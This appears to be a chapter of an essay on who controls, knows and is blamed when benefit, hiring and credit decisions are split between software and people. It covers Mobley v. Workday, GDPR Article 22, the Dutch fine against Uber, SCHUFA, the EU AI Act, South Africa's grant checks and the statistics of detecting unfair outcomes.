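Some reviewers deserve the blame they get and are not crumple zones. A caseworker who has an hour for each file, can see the reasons for the score and is allowed to reverse it has both control and knowledge, and deserves criticism for approving an obvious mistake. Managers who forbid overrides, as some did in Poland, take away that control and make their staff crumple zones.

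### The software decided, or a person did

An institution that divides a decision between software and people can try two opposite excuses. It can say that the software decided, so no person is to blame, or that a person decided, so the software is irrelevant.

Air Canada tried the first excuse in 2024. Its customer-service chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. As Montgomery recounts, the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the tools it gives customers. Workday, an American company that sells personnel software, relies on the second excuse, saying that its software evaluates qualifications and that employers choose whom to hire.

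Montgomery treats the two accounts as a single way of avoiding accountability, in which one institution can switch between them. Her examples do not show this, because each of the two companies used only one account. But an office could tell an applicant on the phone that the system refused her, and tell a regulator that a caseworker signed the decision. In Europe it would have a legal reason to tell the regulator this, because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

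Either excuse may be true. Some employers probably do ignore the scores they pay for. An organisation that says its staff decide should be able to produce records of how long they spent on each case and how often they departed from the software's suggestion. If they agreed with it 9,990 times out of 10,000, either the software is very accurate or nobody is checking it, and rechecking a few hundred files would show which.

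### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in San Francisco has been hearing Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday since 2023. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, has a finance degree. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday to collect and screen applications, and all of them rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 in the morning, and another was for a post that matched the work he was already doing at the same company as a contractor. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

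The surviving part of Mobley's case concerns disparate impact. Under American law, a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. Mobley therefore doesn't need to find a person to blame, but he must show a significant disparity, identify the practice, and prove that the practice caused it.

Workday's main defence is that it is a software vendor and that job discrimination laws apply to employers. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes a company statement that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. The defence did well at first. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was supposed to be discriminatory (quoted in Law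 and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024). She let Mobley file a new complaint.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the second complaint on 12 July. At this stage a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true and asks only whether they add up to a plausible case. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when employers delegate to it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could escape the law by buying a program to do what they may not ask an outside contractor to do.

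She used an example to distinguish a tool from an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The judge also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers who buy it do not know this. The lawyer acknowledged that employers would have to know what was happening to be sued for intentional discrimination. So it appeared that nobody would be liable if the law did not reach vendors. In Matthias's terms, the vendor has the knowledge and the employers have the control. Lin wrote that the law on agents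 exists to fill this gap. The vendor in her example knows exactly what the tool does, so the gap does not come from the machine being unpredictable.

Workday won some points in the same order. Lin ruled that the company is not an "employment agency", because it screens applicants but does not find them. She also dismissed the claims that it had discriminated intentionally and that it had aided and abetted discrimination by employers.

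The court next considered whether applicants could sue together. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that nobody belonged in the group because, it said, it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She added that software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

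In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, but dismissed some of the California claims and let the plaintiffs amend them. They did, and on 22 June she allowed the California claims to go ahead. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the defence lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), she accepted that the plaintiffs had adequately connected the case to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also held that under California law a company in Workday's position is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs.

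The June ruling also allowed a claim about proxies to proceed. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen out applicants because of them. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. She did not rule on whether they were true. In July, Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Workday had failed to get permission for an early appeal on the age claim.

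The case has now moved from allegations to evidence. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone whom Workday's tools had screened, possibly millions of people. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the defence firm Duane Morris, summarised their statistics. The plaintiffs say that Black applicants' rejection rates differ from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. They also point to rejections that came quickly, at night and at weekends, as a sign that no person had read the application.

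A figure like 18 standard deviations rules out chance as the cause of a gap, but it does not measure the gap's size. Suppose a million people apply, a tenth of them are Black, and employers reject 90% overall. Rejection rates of 91.6% for Black applicants and 89.8% for everyone else would already be about 18 standard deviations apart. That gap would still matter to the roughly 1,800 people affected. The figure also does not show whether the software, the recruiters or differences between the jobs caused the gap.

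Workday's reply of 10 November concentrates on this weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the case concerns three features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer switches on and sets up for itself. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. According to Workday, the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

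That comparison is suggestive but weak. Nearly everyone who applies for many jobs is rejected or ignored by most employers, so the outcomes could look alike even if the software had raised the rejection rate by several percentage points. It would be better to compare rejection rates at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. The missing age data is a bigger problem for both sides, because without it nobody can show whether the tools treated older applicants worse.

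The plaintiffs also lack access to some existing evidence. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026), by the same lawyers, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its attorneys had selected the data and lawyer-client privilege protected it. There are good reasons for privilege, including that companies might otherwise avoid testing. Still, a company can defend itself fully against liability without giving the people affected the explanation that accountability calls for.

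So far, the court has ruled on who can be sued. A vendor can be liable as the agent of employers that delegate screening to it, even if software does the screening. These rulings come from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow them. No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone, that its customers actually delegated rejections to it, or that any applicant lost a job because of a score. Lin will hold a hearing in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to a Reuters story that Boursorama carried in French as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

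Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains that if Workday persuades the judge at that hearing to break up the age group as well, the group's members can sue individually. Each would have to prove a pattern from a handful of their own rejections, which few people could afford to do.

### Control, knowledge and blame in the five arrangements

The table applies the two conditions to the benefits office. Its last column shows who tends to get the blame, rather than who deserves it. The entries in that column are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

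| Arrangement | Who had control | Who had knowledge | Who is usually blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends, person decides | The caseworker on paper; in practice also the managers who set the workload and the rules on overrides | The caseworker knows the file and the supplier knows the model; often nobody knows both | The caseworker who signed |
| Algorithm decides, person hears appeals | The managers and the supplier; an appeal officer only once someone appeals | The applicant knows the facts; the supplier can test the model; the office knows little about refusals that nobody contests | "The system", or the applicant for not appealing |
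| Algorithm flags, person investigates | Managers over the threshold for a flag; the investigator over what follows | The investigator, but only about flagged files | The investigator for a false accusation; the software for fraud it missed |
| Algorithm decides easy cases, passes on hard ones | Managers over the two cut-off scores; caseworkers over the hard files | Caseworkers know the hard files; nobody has read the 8,000 others | Caseworkers for the hard files; "computer error" for the rest |
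| Person decides, algorithm checks afterwards | The caseworker at the time; supervisors for later decisions | The caseworker knows the file; supervisors can see patterns across files | The caseworker whose decisions the software singles out |

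## What the law counts as a human decision

The rights of the woman whose payslips stopped while she was in hospital would depend on whether a caseworker took any real part in refusing her housing support. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing support has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

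The ban has exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the organisation must still protect people when an exception applies, and the contract and consent exceptions explicitly require it to let them contest the decision with a human being. A benefits office would usually rely on a law, so its applicants would depend on the safeguards in that law.

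Under other articles of the GDPR, an organisation that makes such decisions must also tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### The incentive to add a person

These rules apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. If the benefits office automates its decisions openly, it needs a law that permits this, and it has to tell applicants that software decides and explain how. If a signature from its one remaining caseworker on every letter, mostly unread, were enough to count as a human decision, the office would avoid these requirements and applicants would get the same letters.

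An organisation that added a nominal person to an automated decision would not escape every duty. Applicants could still ask for the data it holds about them and have errors corrected, and in most European countries a public office has to give reasons for a refusal anyway. A private lender or a company that hires drivers through an app often has no general duty to give reasons, so it gains more from adding a nominal person.

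Applicants can also lose their protection when a person is really involved in the decision. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each file, sees a score such as 0.82 beside it and usually follows the score has probably made a human decision. The applicant may then have no right to learn how the office calculated the score, even though it determined the outcome of most cases like hers.

### What a reviewer needs

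In joint guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority went a little further in draft guidance in March 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the guidance as requiring reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

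Meaningful involvement requires information, authority and the practical ability to depart from the algorithm's output. A caseworker who signs every letter without time to use the information has the authority but not the practical ability to do this. Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to override the output lacked the authority.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court ruled that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human reviewers may therefore have to prove what they did.

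The guidelines focus less on what reviewers know about the algorithm. A caseworker who reads the whole file and has the authority to reverse any refusal would meet them, even if she has never seen the training data or a colleague's decisions. She could spend a year approving refusals of people with gaps in their payslips, each defensible on its own, without learning that many of these people had been ill.

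### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned a process with no human reviewer. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and automatically deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or a rating that was too low. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement that "there was no human assessment here." The authority also found that drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently.

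Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the grounds for suspecting fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. An honest driver may take a longer route because a burst water main has closed the road, or abandon a trip because the passenger never appeared. A reviewer could have asked the driver or looked up the road closure before Uber suspended the account.

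The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint also covered the poor information Uber gave drivers, for which the Dutch authority had already fined it €10 million, and transfers of data outside the EU, for which it had fined Uber €290 million. Press reports put the number of drivers who complained at 171, but the Dutch authority has not published how many lost their accounts.

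Uber is appealing. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, as the GDPR allows. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, and the maximum is 4%.

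The appeal will probably have to settle a question of fact, whether people reviewed the permanent bans, and one of law, whether a brief suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The authority seems to have the better case on the second question, because a driver who cannot work on a Friday and Saturday night may lose a large part of the week's income.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers clearly enough that software was making these decisions. People rarely use a right they do not know they have. PPC Land reports that, according to the authority's research, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

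The authority describes the breaches as a lack of human involvement and a lack of information. It did not have to decide whether the ratings were fair. If passengers marked down drivers with a foreign accent, a reviewer who saw only a low average could have confirmed every deactivation. That would have remedied the main breach, the lack of human involvement, but drivers with accents would have kept losing their accounts.

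### When the score is the decision

Uber made its own decisions, but many organisations buy a score from another company and then decide what to do with it. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her, so she asked the agency to explain. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday argues in Derek Mobley's case against it.

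The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the applicant could ask only the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her. Judge Lin's hypothetical vendor in the Workday case raised a similar problem, and both courts responded by extending the law to the company with the knowledge.

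A supplier that sends scores to the benefits office may therefore count in law as making the decisions, even though a caseworker signs every letter. This depends on how strongly the caseworkers rely on the scores, and the Court gave no percentage. If 3,000 applicants score above the office's threshold and the caseworkers refuse 2,950 of them, they look much like the banks in the SCHUFA case. With 2,000 refusals, it is hard to say whether the supplier is making the decisions.

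Caseworkers may also agree with the model at a high rate simply because it is accurate. If they checked each file for an hour before agreeing, their refusals would count as human decisions under the 2018 guidelines, but a court that looked only at the agreement rate might decide otherwise.

### What explanation a person is owed

If a decision counts as automated, the person affected can ask for the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what the answer must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which withheld details of the check as a trade secret.

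The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

An applicant for housing support might then receive a letter like this: "Your score was 0.82. Without the three-month gap in your payslips it would have been 0.35, and we would have approved your application." She can then send a letter from the hospital and ask a caseworker to ignore the gap. But she cannot tell why a gap counts against anyone. The reason lies in how caseworkers treated past applicants, and the judgment gives her no right to see those applicants' files.

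The Court held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. A judge may therefore see details of the algorithm that the person it scored does not.

National courts are applying these principles. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

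### The AI Act's three duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its protections can apply whether or not software decides alone. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used for public benefits, credit scoring and hiring. Three articles deal with people's part in these decisions.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes a decision about them or helps to make one. This duty to inform removes much of the incentive to add a nominal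 decision-maker, since the office would have to tell applicants about the model either way.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A family whose caseworker followed the score after 20 minutes with the file could use this right, although they might have no rights under Article 22.

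The AI Act gives the reviewer more information than the GDPR does, because it requires the system to come with instructions for interpreting its output. These should describe the training data where appropriate, but the reviewer has no right to inspect the data itself. The provider must examine the data for bias before selling the system, under rules that also cover the use of sensitive data. Regulators have the widest access and can inspect the full training data where their work requires it. They can also request the system's automatically recorded logs, which deployers must normally keep for at least six months, and could use them to compare thousands of decisions.

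The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, although Article 22 could apply. A system can also avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only looks for departures from past patterns after people have decided. This resembles the arrangement in which a person decides and an algorithm checks afterwards. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, so the office's scoring model would remain high-risk.

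Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk but is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26.

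### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions, which were generally banned, as long as there are safeguards. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a British company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to make automated decisions, a flexible legal ground that requires no contract or consent. The company must tell people about the automated decisions it makes about them and let them contest these, including through human review. The firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain.

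The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' test into the statute. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

This approach may encourage honesty, as a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pay someone to pretend to make it. Some incentive to pretend remains, because the safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. The British safeguards also provide human review only after the decision, and only for people who object, so nobody has to look at uncontested refusals.

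The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the text would state that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

A South African court considered whether automated checks shut out people who were entitled to a grant. The grant, called Social Relief of Distress, pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with little or no income. People must apply online. The social security agency then compares their details with government databases and asks their banks whether more than R624 came into their accounts that month.

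In January 2025, Judge Twala declared the rules behind both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. In 2020 the agency rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants appeared in unemployment insurance records. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the agency later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong.

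The bank check had a different flaw. It counted every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money an applicant was holding for a relative. Twala ruled that income means regular earnings from work, business or investments. A more accurate database would not have fixed this, because people had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

Applicants could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred them from submitting any evidence they had not given the first time, such as a letter from the relative whose money it was. The tribunal's members were people with the authority to reverse a refusal, but they could not consider the evidence that would have justified doing so. The government conceded during the case that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala doubted that widening it would be enough, because people who need the grant for food cannot wait for an appeal.

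The government had a serious argument for the checks. The grant reaches millions of people, fraud is a real risk, and the Treasury told the court that no other method could establish a person's income as reliably. But Twala found that the state was using the checks to cut the number of recipients and save money. This finding has some support outside the judgment. According to *20 Years of Sassa*, the social development department had said it introduced the bank test to stay within its budget.

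The ruling rests on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. South Africa's data protection law has a rule on solely automated decisions much like Article 22, but Twala did not need it. He called the bank check "fully automated", but it was unlawful because it excluded people who qualified, so having a clerk apply the same rule by hand would not have made it lawful. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, concludes that such systems are not unlawful in themselves but need monitoring. He works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which the appeal court has admitted to the case as a friend of the court.

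The case is still undecided. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. In late November the department was still waiting for the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

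### Who gets to see what

The table sets out what the rules let each person see. "Regulator" here means a regulator that has opened an investigation.

| Rule | Training data | Reasons for a result | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, including Article 22 | Regulator | Affected person, if the decision counts as solely automated; regulator | Regulator |
| AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Regulator; the reviewer gets a description at most | Reviewer, enough to interpret the output; affected person, the system's role and the decision's main elements | Regulator, through the logs |
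| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Regulator | Affected person, if no human was meaningfully involved; regulator | Regulator |
| South African judgment (under appeal) | No new right; the court heard evidence about errors in the databases | No new right, but applicants could send new evidence on appeal | No new right; the court saw statistics and many applicants' sworn statements |

Reviewers fare badly under all of these rules. A caseworker may receive the reasons for a score, but no rule entitles her to see the training data or to compare a file she is reviewing with similar ones. Regulators can see far more, but only if they decide to investigate. According to European figures cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. The Uber investigation began with a complaint in 2020 and led to a fine in 2026, four years after the end of the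 period it covered.

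## Why systemic unfairness is hard to see one case at a time

A caseworker who checks refusals one by one can catch a miscounted payslip or a missing letter. But systemic unfairness shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and each refusal that contributes to it may look reasonable on its own.

### What counts as systemic unfairness

An organisation is systemically unfair to a group if its decisions, taken together, leave members of the group worse off than other people for no reason relevant to the purpose of the decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) defines discrimination similarly, as an unjustified disparity, whatever the decision-maker intended.

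Errors can be common without being systemically unfair. If a benefits office wrongly refuses 5% of entitled applicants in every group, it wrongs many people but no group fares worse than another. An organisation can also be systemically unfair without anyone making a mistake. In 1955 the Duke Power Company, an American electricity firm, began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many of its Black employees. A manager who turned down a Black worker without a diploma was applying the rule correctly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance.

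An unequal outcome can also have a good reason. If group B's applicants earn more on average, fewer of them qualify for housing support, and an office that approves fewer of them may be treating everyone properly. Bad intent is also separate from unfair outcomes. A prejudiced caseworker leaves no pattern in the outcomes if a colleague reverses every biased refusal, and Duke Power's rule would have been unjustified even if its managers had meant well.

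### Measuring it

Suppose that groups A and B each send in 1,000 applications, and the algorithm approves 600 from A and 500 from B. The simplest test of fairness is whether the two groups have equal selection rates. Writing P(approved | A) for the probability that the office approves someone from group A, the condition is:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
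|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The gap is ten percentage points. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. B's rate is 83% of A's, so this gap would not count as one, although 100 more people from B would have received support if B's rate had matched A's.

The gap may have a good reason, so a better test compares people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision, r:

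P(approved | A, r) = P(approved | B, r), for every value of r

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a measure of this kind, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence for discrimination cases in Europe. In the next table, r is income.

| Income | A: applicants | A: approved | B: applicants | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the limit | 750 | 525 (70%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
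| Close to the limit | 250 | 75 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

People with similar incomes have the same chance in both groups, and the whole difference between the groups arises because more of B's applicants are close to the limit. Income is a good reason for refusing housing support. Now suppose the rows were "no gap in payslips" and "gap in payslips", with the same numbers. A gap in payslips doesn't affect what a family is entitled to, so the comparison would hide the unfairness by treating its cause as a legitimate difference. A statistician who compared only Duke Power employees with the same education would have made the same mistake.

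Jung and colleagues show how much the choice of what to adjust for can matter, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a gap of 13 to 14 points. The gap shrank to 3 or 4 points when the researchers adjusted for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, but grew to about 15 when they compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The officers' records included items such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly, so adjusting for them hid a disparity that the need to find weapons could not justify.

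A third test asks whether the algorithm makes mistakes equally often in both groups:

P(refused | entitled, A) = P(refused | entitled, B)

P(approved | not entitled, A) = P(approved | not entitled, B)

| | A: entitled | A: not entitled | B: entitled | B: not entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 525 | 75 | 375 | 125 |
| Refused | 175 | 225 | 125 | 375 |

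Here the algorithm gets one in four cases wrong in every column, so the error rates are equal. The selection rates are still 60% and 50%, because the base rates, the shares of applicants who are entitled, are 70% for A and 50% for B. The office could equalise the selection rates by approving 100 more people from B, but even if all of them were entitled, it would then wrongly refuse 5% of B's entitled applicants and 25% of A's.

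The people approved in A are also more likely to be entitled (525 of 600, or 87.5%) than those approved in B (375 of 500, or 75%). Journalists and researchers in the United States have disagreed about similar differences between groups in COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both sides were right. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that scores cannot both mean the same for each group and treat the groups' errors alike unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof applies to human judges as well as software. *Fairness in Criminal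 Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also describes this trade-off.

Despite the conflict, some measures suit a given decision better than others. The law settles who is entitled to housing support, so the share of entitled people whom the office refuses seems the most important figure, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A caseworker who notices that B does worse cannot tell which of these situations she is in, so she may rely on her beliefs about the cause. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, many of them from technical backgrounds, to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. Participants preferred equal accuracy for two racial groups until they learned that models trained on each group separately had different accuracies. Then they tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer.

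### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a reviewer sees 20 cases a day, ten from group A and ten from group B, and the true approval rates are 60% and 50%. On average, she sees six approvals from A and five from B each day. But the daily counts vary so much by chance that on about two days in five, B gets at least as many approvals as A.

To separate the gap from chance she has to decide how sure she wants to be. A significance level of 5% means that if the groups' true rates were equal, she would report a gap by mistake only one time in 20. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, she would detect it four times in five. The number of decisions she needs from each group is then:

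n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much approvals vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap itself. With 385 decisions from each group, chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than seven points, while a true gap of ten points produces a difference that large about four times in five.

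She therefore needs 770 decisions, or 39 working days. If only a tenth of the applicants belong to B, their applications come in more slowly, and she needs about 2,170 decisions, or 108.5 working days (roughly five months). Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes about four times as many decisions to detect. Telling 60% from 55% takes 1,530 decisions from each group.

The caseworkers in the benefits office read files properly and get through only about 500 a year each. At that rate, a caseworker would need a year and a half to collect 770 decisions and more than four years to collect 2,170, and by then the supplier may well have replaced the model.

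These estimates are generous. They assume that the reviewer writes down every result and knows which group each applicant belongs to, though few files record race or disability. They also cover only the raw gap in selection rates. To compare people with similar incomes, she has to split her cases into smaller sets, and to compare error rates, she can count only the applicants who were entitled.

In simulations in *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, an audit with 500 patients in each group had a 9% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates, and one with 8,000 had a 73% chance. Half of the 78 subgroups in its real dataset had no more than about 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Some groups are too small for any test to find a significant difference. According to Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive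 Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, if a system refuses 90% of everybody, the difference for a group with fewer than 35 members is not significant even if all of them are refused.

### What people notice

Few reviewers run significance tests. Most form impressions, which depend on how the cases are presented. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes several studies in which students reviewed the sex, performance and salary of employees at an imaginary company that discriminated in all ten departments. Students who saw the data in one large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination than those who saw one department at a time. In a similar experiment, reported in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, people easily detected unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned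 less within a department, but found it harder to detect when that sex still earned more.

Reviewers can do better when the pattern is extreme. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught 247 people a rule for awarding pay rises, then had them judge 256 decisions one at a time, each shown with the employee's scores, name and portrait. The fictional panel had denied a rise to half of the women who deserved one and given one to half of the men who did not. Judging by their sensitivity scores, participants flagged roughly three-quarters of the unjust decisions and about one in six of the just ones.

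But their expectations influenced what they flagged. They were more likely to suspect decisions against women and in favour of men than the reverse, whether or not the decision was just. In another study, the panel favoured women instead. Participants' tendency to suspect decisions against women almost disappeared but did not reverse, even though they saw 256 decisions showing the opposite pattern.

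The participants also had far more help than a caseworker gets. They had practised the correct rule until they could apply it and had heard of complaints of bias. Above all, the gap was wide, with the panel giving rises to 75% of the men and 25% of the women. By the formula above, about a dozen decisions from each group are enough to reveal a gap that size, compared with 385 for a gap of ten points.

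### Missing cases and missing outcomes

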